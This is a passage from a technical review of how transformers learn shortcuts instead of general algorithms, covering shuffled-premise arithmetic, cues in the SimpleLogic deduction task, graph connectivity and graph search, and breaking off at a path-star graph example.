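Every network gets worse as more variables are subtracted, and Lin and colleagues conclude that more data don't fix the underlying flaw. But a network that only chained numbers would score close to the 4% guessing rate in every column after the first. One that is right 81% of the time with three subtracted variables has learned something much more general, even if it still does poorly in the hardest cases. All-subtraction chains are also rare in training, which could explain part of the remaining weakness. If a quarter of the later premises subtract a variable, only about one five-step problem in 256 has four of them.

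Adding more orders of the same templates did not have this benefit. Lin and colleagues tried data sets with one, five, ten or all possible orders per template. When trained on all possible orders (7.6 million problems), a pretrained 24-layer network began to overfit quickly.

The patching evidence for chaining comes from a pretrained 24-layer network, because the 12-layer one was too inaccurate to analyse. On three-step problems with no subtracted variable, only the activations at the numbers and at the output affected the answer, as expected if the network was joining the numbers directly. When a premise subtracted a variable, the activations at that variable also affected the answer. This suggests that the network chained numbers when it could and looked up a variable only when it was subtracted. The variable-binding network that Wu and colleagues studied similarly combined an early rule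 with a general method.

A more direct test would compare the wrong answers with those that chaining predicts, such as 21 in the example above. Kawata and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the halfway token, so we can be more confident that they identified the shortcut correctly.

### Tests on large language models

Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to four large models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They told the models to answer immediately, and chose problems whose intermediate results lay between 0 and 22 so the models didn't need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two, so the number of steps alone can't explain the fall.

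Results were similar when the same problems were written in words, about people and their apples. With the premises in the order needed for the calculation, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94% with no subtracted variables, 47% with one and 28% with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 98%, 79% and 35%. Premise order had a smaller effect on GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 5% right when the order was reversed and both variables were subtracted.

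These results are consistent with number-chaining, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments on small networks because Lin and colleagues didn't control the large models' training data or examine their activations. A model might also do badly because text rarely contains expressions like 6 − c where the value of c still has to be worked out.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones can do much more without written steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. Putting irrelevant filler text, such as a list of numbers, before the answer raised this to 51%. GPT-6 Astra's estimated time horizon suggests further large gains. General scores like these can't be used to tell whether subtracted variables still cause unusual difficulty. That would require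 repeating the original comparison on the newer models.

A newer study of premise order itself, *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026), uses a task in which adding the numbers doesn't help. Tao gave models rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant ones such as F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and asked for G(F(3)). Because the outputs are arbitrary, a model has to find the rule for F(3) and then the rule for G(7). Tao tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 problems, each presented in the same 50 orders.

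The more accurate models kept different orders of the rules more distinct in their activations. To measure this, Tao averaged a model's activations over all the problems in each order, then divided the variation between these averages by the variation among problems in the same order. The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.86 in the easiest setting and 0.62 with three lookups, though the second result was inconclusive after adjusting for model size. The measure may partly reflect superficial differences in position, and a correlation can't show that representing the order helps. Still, the result fits the idea that a model has to keep track of where the rules are to follow links through them when they are shuffled, but not to add up the visible numbers.

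### Why variety helps in one task and not in the other

In both tasks, variety works against a rule based on position. Varied gaps weaken the links between fixed places in the copying task, and shuffled premises make it useless to assume that the latest result is the one needed next. The tasks differ in what the network can learn instead. In the copying task, the main alternative is to match the trigger, which takes a single comparison and works at any position. In the arithmetic task, the general method has to match variable names, find the order of the premises and carry a value through several operations. The network can instead chain the visible numbers, which is much simpler and isn't affected by shuffling.

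A shortcut's accuracy on the training data doesn't determine whether a network will rely on it. The halfway rule was right on every training sequence, but networks abandoned it when the gaps were varied enough. Chaining was right on just under half of the shuffled problems with two or more steps, yet the 12-layer network appears to have kept relying on it for long chains.

A theorem about a simplified network explains the copying result, and experiments with three-layer networks support it. For the arithmetic task, Lin and colleagues' experiments establish that shuffling the training premises lowers accuracy and that the errors concentrate on subtracted variables. The patching results make chaining a likely cause. Networks plausibly settle on chaining because it is easier to learn, but no known quantity like the max-sum ratio predicts when they should switch to the general method.

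Shuffling doesn't always lead to this kind of shortcut. LEGO clauses also arrive in random order, and both BERT and ALBERT learned chains of 12 variables. But these models received feedback on the intermediate variables and had no causal mask. GPT-2 has a causal mask, so the position where it can first work out a variable changes with the order of the premises. The mask may be part of the problem. Vompa and Tammet (2026) found in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* that letting all the premises in a logic task attend to one another raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 8 percentage points on average, for problems no larger or deeper than those in training.

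Changing the training problems would test the explanation more directly than adding more premise orders. If most premises subtracted a variable, chaining would rarely give the right answer in training, so there would be more pressure on a network that learned chaining first to replace it. This differs from selecting problems by depth, which matters for graph connectivity. Written steps would avoid much of the difficulty, because the network could write the results in the order they must be computed, whatever the order of the premises.

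## Logical deduction and cues in the training data

In the shuffled arithmetic task, different training problems might have made number-chaining less useful to the network. Researchers have also tried changing the training problems for logical deduction, where shortcuts rely on cues. A cue is a feature, such as the length of a problem, that correlates with the right answer but doesn't determine it. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), a different group from the designers of LEGO, argued that such cues come from logic itself and that removing them all is infeasible. Vompa and Tammet (2026) nevertheless trained networks that solved nearly all problems from a distribution not used in training.

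The task that Zhang and colleagues designed is called SimpleLogic. Each problem contains facts, if-then rules and a query, and the network must say whether the query follows. Suppose the facts are B and C, and there are three rules:

- if A and B, then D
- if B, then E
- if B and C, then F

E and F follow from the facts, but D doesn't because nothing establishes A. The right answer is therefore "true" for query F and "false" for query D, where "false" means only that the query can't be proved.

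The real problems use adjectives from a list of 150 instead of letters, as in "Alice is happy", and the adjectives' meanings don't matter. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three premises. In *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, co-author Van den Broeck (2023) put the number of possible problems at about 10^360, so no network could memorise them.

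The intended chain of reasoning is forward chaining. The solver applies every rule whose premises it has established, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches the query or finds nothing new. The depth of a provable query is the number of rounds this takes, from 0 to 6. F has depth 1. A fourth rule, "if E and F, then G", would give G a depth of 2.

### A correct solution that fits inside BERT

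Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of parameters that let BERT carry out forward chaining. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four blocks, one for the conclusion and three for the premises. Each block identifies an adjective and has a truth value, which is 1 if the network has proved the adjective and 0 if not. Rules with fewer than three premises get dummy premises that are always true.

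Every later layer performs one round. Three attention heads, one for each premise, look for a rule whose conclusion is the same adjective, preferring one that the network has already proved, and copy its truth value. The copy is slightly inexact. It lies between 0.8 and 1 for a proved adjective and between 0 and 0.2 for any other. The feed-forward network adds the three copied values to get a sum s and computes

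truth value of the conclusion = 10 × [ max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4) ]

If the network has proved all three premises, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If one is missing, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0.

With n layers, this construction solves every problem up to depth n − 2. The 12-layer version had 100% accuracy up to depth 10, well beyond the six rounds that SimpleLogic requires. So if a trained BERT fails on the task, it can't be because it has too few layers or parameters.

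### Two ways of sampling the same problems

Drawing problems uniformly would give poor training data, since over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods. In Rule-Priority sampling, a program chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules to include, draws them at random and then works out the answer. In Label-Priority sampling, the program first decides which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with this choice. Either method can produce any problem in the space, so a network that had learned forward chaining should do well on both.

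BERT did well only on the kind it had trained on. The table gives its accuracy in percent at each depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
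| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

The last row is especially hard to reconcile with forward chaining. A network that followed the steps but could complete only a few would do worst on the deepest problems, but this one was close to chance at depth 2 and better at depth 6.

Training on both kinds together gave high accuracy on both. But when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority sampling slightly, so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy fell to 55% at depth 6. The published version, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023), adds similar results for T5, another pretrained transformer.

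### How the number of rules gives away the answer

The share of provable queries in Rule-Priority problems is 49.9% for problems with 38 rules and 92.7% for those with 80. A network could therefore do better than guessing by answering "true" whenever a problem has more than about 40 rules, regardless of their content.

A query is more likely to be provable when there are more rules or facts, because an additional rule or fact can create a proof but can never invalidate one. Rule length is another cue, because a rule with three premises is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Graph problems have similar cues, such as the number of edges at a node.

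To find out whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until half the queries were provable at every count up to 80. They generated ten times as many problems as they needed so that they could keep the size of the data set and the mix of rule counts the same. At depth 6, the network trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems was 95.5% accurate on ordinary problems and 88.3% accurate on balanced ones. On Label-Priority problems of that depth, a network trained on balanced problems scored 68.1%, compared with 57.3% for the network trained on ordinary ones.

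The rule count probably explains most of the seven-point fall. Zhang and colleagues attribute all of it to the rule count, but the balanced problems also seem somewhat harder, since even the network trained on them scored 94.4% on balanced problems and 97.0% on ordinary ones. The gain on Label-Priority problems is better evidence that the cue had been interfering with learning, but the balanced network still got nearly a third of the deepest ones wrong. Either it relied on other cues or it failed to learn the procedure for some other reason.

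The number of problems needed grows quickly as more cues are removed at once. If a share p of the problems with certain features are provable, and p is above one half, discarding provable problems until the two classes are balanced requires starting with about 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many problems as the final data set will contain. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable, so the factor is 5.5. If the average rule length must also fall within a narrow range, 97.5% are provable and the factor is 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises the share to 99.1% and the factor to 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing cues jointly is computationally infeasible, and add that some cues may be too complicated for anyone to identify.

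### How far the argument reaches

The useful goal is to weaken the cues that are easier to learn than deduction. Removing every cue would be the wrong goal even if it were feasible. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with the task of deciding whether two bits differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the answer, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs too would require adding each pair again with the wrong answer, which would leave nothing to learn. In SimpleLogic, the existence of a proof is likewise a feature that predicts the answer perfectly.

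The waste that Zhang and colleagues calculated also comes only from discarding problems. Editing a problem to change its answer while keeping its cues nearly the same avoids it.

Logic does not determine the strength or direction of a cue. More facts make a proof more likely when problems are otherwise alike, but the sampling method can outweigh this effect. In Vompa and Tammet's Label-Priority data, provable problems tend to have fewer facts than unprovable ones (a correlation of −0.17).

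### Pairs of nearly identical problems

Vompa and Tammet used this kind of editing in a method called r2, which pairs each training problem with a similar one that has the opposite answer. In the example above, replacing "if B and C, then F" with "if A and C, then F" makes F unprovable without changing the number of facts or rules, the rule lengths or the number of times F appears.

For a provable Rule-Priority problem, the program removes rules or facts until the proof breaks, and usually adds a substitute for each one it removes. It does this in a way that keeps the remaining chains of deduction long, so that depth doesn't become a new cue. For an unprovable problem, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion.

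The method targets both superficial cues, which a network can get by counting, and structural cues, which depend on how the rules fit together. In the Rule-Priority data, it reduced the correlation between provability and the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and the correlation between provability and the number of rules that conclude the query from 0.49 to 0.13. The correlations fell because the edited problems have the opposite correlations from the originals. As Vompa and Tammet acknowledge, a network that could tell edited problems from original ones could therefore still use the cues within each group.

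Vompa and Tammet also balanced the unprovable problems differently. Earlier work measured the depth of these problems by searching backwards from the query. With that measure, forward chaining on random unprovable problems tends to stop after only a few rounds, so a long chain of deductions suggests that the query is provable. Vompa and Tammet instead counted the rounds until forward chaining finds nothing new, and balanced the answers at each depth.

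### Learning from written steps without writing them

The change that helped most was to the training objective. Vompa and Tammet's "corrective objective" trains the network on each problem both to answer directly and to write out the deductions. An attention mask prevents either output from attending to the other, so the direct answer can't copy from the written steps. But the same parameters produce both, so whatever the network learns about applying rules while writing steps is available when it answers directly.

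The networks were small versions of the Llama 3 architecture, without feed-forward networks in the runs below. They trained only on Rule-Priority problems with up to 30 adjectives and a depth of up to 6. The table shows their accuracy on Label-Priority problems of the same size when they answered directly:

| Network and training | Depth 0–6 | Depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, answers only, causal mask | 56.8% | 48.2% |
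| 8 layers, corrective objective, no causal mask on the problem | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Same, with paired problems | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| Same, 16 layers | 96.6% | 60.3% |
| Same, 32 layers | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| Same, 128 layers | 100.0% | 93.2% |

The paired problems doubled the amount of training data. With the total held constant, they still raised accuracy at depths up to 6 from 77% to 85%, averaged over three runs, so the extra data doesn't explain their benefit.

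Without the corrective objective, the pairs could lower accuracy. An 8-layer network with a causal mask, trained only on answers, got 88% of new Rule-Priority problems right without the pairs and 56% with them. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a network relying entirely on cues has no usable learning signal when the cues disappear. The right procedure still fits the data perfectly, but training doesn't easily find it.

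Adding layers didn't help without the corrective objective. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers trained only on problem-answer pairs scored 66%, 54% and 62% on Label-Priority problems. With the corrective objective, extra layers helped much more than extra attention heads. Repeating one layer eight times worked better than using eight separate layers, provided the layers included feed-forward networks.

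Answering directly was as accurate as writing out the steps only up to the depth of the training problems. On deeper Label-Priority problems, the 128-layer network got 93% right when it answered directly and 98% when it wrote out its steps. On problems with up to 60 adjectives, it got 78% and 83%. More layers did not always help, since a 96-layer network did worse on the deeper problems than a 64-layer one.

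Training apparently did not produce a solution as compact as the hand-built one, which needs eight layers for depth 6. The trained networks needed 16 layers on Rule-Priority problems and 48 on Label-Priority ones to match written steps at every depth up to 6.

Probes suggest that the networks used more than one method. When every rule had a single premise, an 8-layer network's answer became readable after roughly log₂(d) layers for a deduction of depth d. We would expect this if the network took the shortcut of merging "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" into "if A, then C". With three premises per rule, the answer became readable only once the number of layers matched d, as in forward chaining. Merging is much harder in this case because the combined rules accumulate premises. The probes only detect when the answer is present, so they can't establish how the network computed it.

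### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that transformers trained only on answers fail when the sampling method changes. Van den Broeck predicted in 2023 that bigger transformers wouldn't solve the problem, because the existing ones were already 99% accurate. Vompa and Tammet's results without the corrective objective are consistent with that prediction. They disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether cues that remain in the training data prevent a network from learning to generalise. The deep networks became nearly perfect on Label-Priority problems within the training depth even though their training data still contained cues, so removing every cue can't be necessary.

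The most important difference between the studies is the training objective. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT only on the final answers, while Vompa and Tammet's networks also learned from the intermediate deductions. Averaged over all the 8-layer configurations, learning from these deductions added 19 percentage points to direct accuracy on Label-Priority problems no larger or deeper than those in training. Paired problems added 7 points when the networks also learned from the deductions, and nothing when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues' negative result still stands for training on final answers alone.

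Model depth matters too, but only in combination with the objective. The attention mask can't explain the difference between the studies, because BERT already lets all the tokens in a problem attend to one another. Vompa and Tammet did make the input easier to read by using symbols instead of English sentences and marking each one as a fact, premise, conclusion or query.

The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the studies measure the depth of unprovable problems differently. BERT trained on Rule-Priority problems averaged 88% on Label-Priority ones across depths 0 to 6, slightly more than the 8-layer network with all of Vompa and Tammet's changes. Another of their 8-layer networks, with six attention heads instead of four, reached 93%, and a single layer repeated eight times, with feed-forward networks, reached 96%. They trained no network deeper than eight layers without paired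 problems, so it is unknown whether the deeper networks needed the pairs.

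## Graph connectivity: training only on problems within the model's reach

In the deduction task, BERT had enough layers to solve every training problem by forward chaining. If some training problems need more layers than a network has, the network can't learn to solve them properly, but it can still reduce its training error by guessing. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that such problems push a network towards a shortcut that also gives wrong answers on problems the network could have solved.

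Their task uses graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of edges leads from one to the other, and their distance is the number of edges on the shortest such path. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes, so even a graph in several pieces has a finite diameter. The network receives the whole graph and must output whether each pair of nodes is connected. The intended chain starts at one node, goes to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and continues until there are no new nodes to reach.

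Matrix multiplication can do the same job. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes or if they are the same node, and 0 otherwise. In the power Aᵏ, the entry for nodes i and j is the number of ways to get from i to j in k steps, where staying in place counts as a step. Suppose a graph has five nodes, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and node 5 on its own. The row for node 1 changes as follows:

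| Power | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Node 4 is three edges away from node 1, so the entry for nodes 1 and 4 is zero until the third power. The entry for nodes 1 and 5 is zero in every power. Once the power is at least the diameter, an entry is non-zero exactly when its two nodes are connected.

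### How far a given number of layers can reach

Transformers can compute these powers in large jumps. To work out how large, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified network called the Disentangled Transformer. It has no feed-forward networks, and each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them. The layer also replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero:

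new part of h = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h

Here n is the number of nodes, h holds one vector per node, and W contains the layer's trainable weights. At the start, each node's vector lists the node itself and its neighbours.

Suppose each node has a list of every node within m steps. If W is the identity matrix, two nodes have a positive attention score when their lists overlap, which means they are at most 2m steps apart. Each node then receives the other's list, which reaches m steps further. One layer therefore extends the lists from m steps to 3m, turning Aᵐ into A³ᵐ. Starting from m = 1, L layers cover distances up to 3ᴸ. This computational shortcut is exactly correct on every graph whose diameter is at most 3ᴸ.

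No other choice of non-negative weights does better. If there are enough nodes, every L-layer network of this type fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. Ye and colleagues call 3ᴸ the network's capacity. The layer counts that Merrill and Sabharwal calculated for connectivity are sufficient but may not be necessary. An exact limit is more useful here because it lets researchers separate the training graphs a particular network can solve from those it can't.

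Trained networks had the same limit. Two-layer Disentangled Transformers trained on 24-node graphs were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to distance 9 and unreliable beyond it. With three layers and 64-node graphs, the limit was distance 27. An ordinary two-layer transformer also became unreliable beyond distance 9.

### Failure on chains and cliques

Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a billion random 20-node graphs, where each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. They used each graph only once, and there are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs of this size.

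A graph counted as correct only if the network got every pair of nodes right. By this measure, the networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes and on graphs made of two separate cliques of ten nodes (groups in which every node is joined to every other). The measure is strict, so near-zero accuracy doesn't mean that most pairs were wrong.

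The failure can't be due to too few layers, because a two-layer model can handle paths of up to nine edges. The ends of a ten-node chain are exactly nine edges apart, and any two nodes in a clique are one edge apart.

### A part that follows edges and a part that counts them

The names of the nodes shouldn't matter, so renaming them should only rename the entries in the output. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer of a Disentangled Transformer has this symmetry and its weights are non-negative, the weights must be a sum of two parts. Where a layer compares the neighbours of nodes i and j, the attention score is

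score(i, j) = a × shared(i, j) + b × degree(i) × degree(j)

The first term counts the neighbours that i and j share. The degree of a node is its number of neighbours, and both terms count each node as its own neighbour. Training sets the numbers a and b. The weights that produce the first term form the algorithmic channel, which computes matrix powers by combining neighbouring stretches of the graph. The heuristic channel produces the second term and ignores where the two nodes are in the graph.

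The degree term is a statistical shortcut. In a random graph, two nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component, so a high product of degrees is a good sign that they are connected. But if the graph consists of two separate cliques of ten nodes, nodes from different cliques each have degree 10 and share no neighbours. The first term is then zero and the degree term is 100b, so any weight on the heuristic channel pushes the model towards predicting a connection that doesn't exist.

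Whether training raises or lowers b depends on the balance between two groups of pairs. For a simplified loss function, the slope of the loss with respect to b is proportional to the average over training graphs of

Σ over unconnected pairs of D(i, j) − Σ over connected pairs of D(i, j) × (1 − p(i, j)) / p(i, j)

D(i, j) is how much the output for the pair (i, j) rises when b rises, and p(i, j) is the probability the network currently gives to i and j being connected. Training lowers b if the total is positive and raises it if the total is negative.

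The factor (1 − p)/p makes distant pairs very influential. A connected pair that the algorithmic channel already identifies as connected, with p = 0.99, contributes only about 0.01 × D in favour of the heuristic. A connected pair beyond the network's capacity, with p = 0.01, contributes 99 × D. The algorithmic channel can't reach such a pair even with more training, so only the heuristic channel can reduce the error.

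Ye and colleagues prove that a connected graph with a diameter above 3ᴸ pushes b up when the heuristic channel is at zero. A disconnected graph within capacity pushes b down if the penalty for false connections outweighs the reward for true ones. In their theorem about the whole training distribution, the heuristic channel similarly ends at zero if the penalty is larger than the reward when training settles, but the theorem doesn't establish which mixtures of graphs meet this condition.

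The theorem's focus on connected graphs also fits the 20-node experiment poorly. With an edge probability of 8%, a graph has about four isolated nodes on average, so hardly any of the training graphs were connected. The formula still implies the same kind of pressure when a disconnected graph contains one long piece, and distant pairs inside such pieces probably mattered most in practice.

### Choosing graphs that the network can solve

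The proposed remedy is to leave out training graphs whose diameter exceeds the network's capacity. Ye and colleagues first tried this with a one-layer Disentangled Transformer on eight-node graphs. On unrestricted data, both channels grew for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. The algorithmic channel then grew relative to the heuristic channel but did not eliminate it. When the researchers trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights, measured by their squared size, rose to nearly 100%.

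Single-layer networks did best overall when trained on graphs with diameters up to 3, the limit of what one layer can solve. Networks trained on diameters up to 2 solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, although one layer can solve both. Networks trained on diameters up to 4 struggled on both lengths. The training set should therefore include the hardest graphs the network can solve and leave out any that are even slightly harder.

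Training on a few graphs beyond the model's capacity did no harm. As the researchers gradually mixed them back in, the network still solved the test chains perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel made up more than about 90% of the weights. One likely reason is that the degree rule doesn't reliably distinguish distant connected pairs from unconnected ones, so training moves its prediction for both towards the share of these pairs that are connected. If that share is small, the prediction stays well below one half and the network still outputs "not connected".

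The remedy also worked on transformers with feed-forward layers and standard connections between layers, though their attention still used ReLU instead of softmax. A two-layer network trained on 20-node graphs with diameters of at most 9 generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques than a network trained on unrestricted graphs. Ye and colleagues did not separate these networks' weights into channels, so the evidence that the networks had been using degrees is indirect.

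Ye and colleagues report that networks with more layers also failed to generalise from unrestricted graphs, which is difficult to reconcile with this explanation. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and the diameter of a 20-node graph can't exceed 19, so every training graph should be within the network's reach. They point to the lack of graphs at the deeper networks' limit, which could explain errors on long chains but less easily explains errors on cliques, where every distance is 1. Having too many graphs beyond capacity may therefore be only one of several reasons why networks fall back on a shortcut.

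The proofs about training also assume more than the experiments do. They require the simplified architecture and loss function, and non-negative weights that start in the two-channel form. In the experiments, networks with random starting weights and no restriction on their signs moved close to that form, which makes the assumption of symmetry fairly reasonable.

### Adding loops after training

Restricting the data keeps a network from learning the wrong method, but does not increase its capacity. A looped network could in principle solve larger problems by applying its layer more times than it did in training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, trained a single attention layer with three loops on groups of four-node chains. It correctly handled two chains of 16 nodes with six loops, but failed with fewer or more.

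They can explain both failures exactly, because their network is simple enough to describe with a single learned number γ. After t loops, its output is

H(t) = E + γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2) × (P^(3ᵗ) − E)

P is a rescaled version of the adjacency matrix, and every entry of E is the same. If γ = 1, each loop triples the exponent of P, and more loops always help. If γ is below 1, the part that depends on the graph shrinks with each loop until only E is left, which makes every pair of nodes look equally connected.

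When there are too few training loops to finish computing all the graph's connections, training sets γ below 1, because moving towards E reduces the remaining error. Distant pairs affect the heuristic channel in much the same way. Training with more loops brings the best value of γ closer to 1 and widens the range of loop counts that work, but it can also make training much slower. From one starting point, networks with up to four training loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight hardly improved. The analysis covers attention without softmax and a symmetrical starting point, so the exact range will not carry over to ordinary looped transformers.

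### Searching for a path

Deciding whether two nodes are connected is easier than choosing a route between them. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave networks a graph with one-way edges and no cycles, a start node, and a goal node reachable from the start. The network had to name the next node on a path to the goal. The difficulty depends on the lookahead, the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

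Random graphs are poor training data for this task because most have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and a lookahead above 6 is extremely unlikely. A network can solve most of them by checking only the nodes near the start node. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a "balanced" distribution in which every lookahead up to a chosen maximum is equally common.

To make a graph with lookahead L, their program creates a chain of L edges from the start to the goal. It then attaches other branches to the start, each at least about as long as the right one, so that the model can't rule out a wrong branch because it ends early. At this stage, the start has no incoming edges and every other node has exactly one. The program removes these cues by adding a chain that leads into the start and extra nodes with varying numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. It is more likely to connect new edges to nodes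 that already have many, which produces a few highly connected nodes and makes a low degree less informative. Finally, the program shuffles the node names.

The researchers trained six-layer networks on 883 million graphs with up to 41 nodes. A network trained on ordinary random graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even ones from its training data, such as 5. A network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20 was nearly perfect on every type of test graph, including ordinary random ones. With training lookaheads only up to 12, the network could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

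The balanced distribution makes hard problems more common, while the remedy for connectivity removes the hardest ones. The two are compatible because both give the network many problems that are difficult but solvable. If a network doubles the distance it covers in each layer, six layers can search 64 steps, so a lookahead of 20 is well within reach. The balanced distribution also weakens cues directly, as Vompa and Tammet did for deduction.

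### Merging paths

Networks trained on balanced graphs seem to search from every node at once. According to Saparov and colleagues, the vector for each node stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, or a set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its set and merges the two sets. If node 1's set extends to node 3 and node 3's set extends to node 5, then after one merge node 1's set extends to node 5. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer.

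The researchers set individual attention weights to zero or to a large value and noted which changes affected the answer. For each weight that mattered, they used activation patching to find which nodes and positions in the input it depended on. They then looked for an unbroken series of merges through which information about every node on the correct path reached the output. They found one in almost all the examples they analysed from networks trained on balanced graphs, but not in an untrained network.

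This links particular operations to the answer, but the analysis discarded operations that didn't fit the expected types. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore can't rule out other methods alongside path-merging. The networks also often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than the training problems required, so training did not reward the most efficient merges. This may be why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 got no further than 14.

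### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, using 236 million examples per run. Even with balanced data, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum number of nodes increased. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports the same trend in separate experiments on star-shaped and closely related graphs.

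Making the networks larger did not solve the problem. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached a mediocre solution faster, but their size had no clear relation to the amount of training they needed to find the right one. Networks with a causal mask and rotary position encoding had similar trouble, as did networks that were given the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

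Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger transformers with standard training won't learn to search robustly, but also say that much larger models might. Their main networks had a hidden size of only 16, so the experiments do little to rule that out. They do show that a network with enough layers and well-designed data can still fail to find the algorithm in a reasonable amount of training.

Model size did help in a different version of the connectivity task. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), the network has to learn one fixed graph from training examples, without ever receiving the graph as input. Each example gives two nodes and whether one can be reached from the other. Larger models learned grid-shaped graphs more easily, but graphs made of many separate chains remained hard. Larger graphs helped more than larger models, perhaps because a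 larger graph supplies more examples of the same regular structure.

### Writing out the search

Saparov and colleagues also trained networks to search in written steps, using depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the node it came from. The input lists the nodes visited so far, and the network predicts the next one. Three layers were enough for all the graph sizes they tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

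They also split each step in two, so that the network first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names that neighbour. Four-layer networks again had more trouble with larger graphs, and making the networks bigger did not help. Writing out the steps therefore removed the need for extra layers, but the networks were still difficult to train.

A later theoretical result suggests that the choice of training data can make depth-first search much easier to learn. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) constructed a two-layer network that performs this search. The first layer records which node came before each token. In the second layer, one attention head favours unvisited neighbours, and another favours, less strongly, the node from which the search arrived. The network therefore backtracks only when the current node has no unvisited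 neighbours.

They then proved that training can find the second layer's attention weights from a single graph shape with the node names shuffled. A central node leads to several dead ends, and the few training steps visit each dead end and return, which covers both kinds of move. The resulting network can search any directed graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, it chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

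This result is consistent with the difficulties Saparov and colleagues found, because Ma and Sojoudi fixed the whole first layer and much of the second before training. Training only had to find the remaining weights, from a specially chosen starting point. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar result for trees that the network discovers as it moves through them. The network trains on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2, with most of its weights frozen for the second stage, and can then search much deeper trees. Neither proof shows that an ordinary transformer, with all its weights free to change, would learn to search from the same data.

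## Finding a path in a star-shaped graph

In the searches above, the network had to output only the next node. The usual way of training language models can waste most of the extra information that writing out the whole path seems to provide. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, using a graph with only one real choice.

Their path-star graph has a start node in the middle and several arms of equal length. The network must write out the arm that ends in a given target. Suppose there are three arms:

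- 7 → 4 → 9 → 2
- 7 → 1 → 6 → 8
- 7 → 3 → 5 → 0

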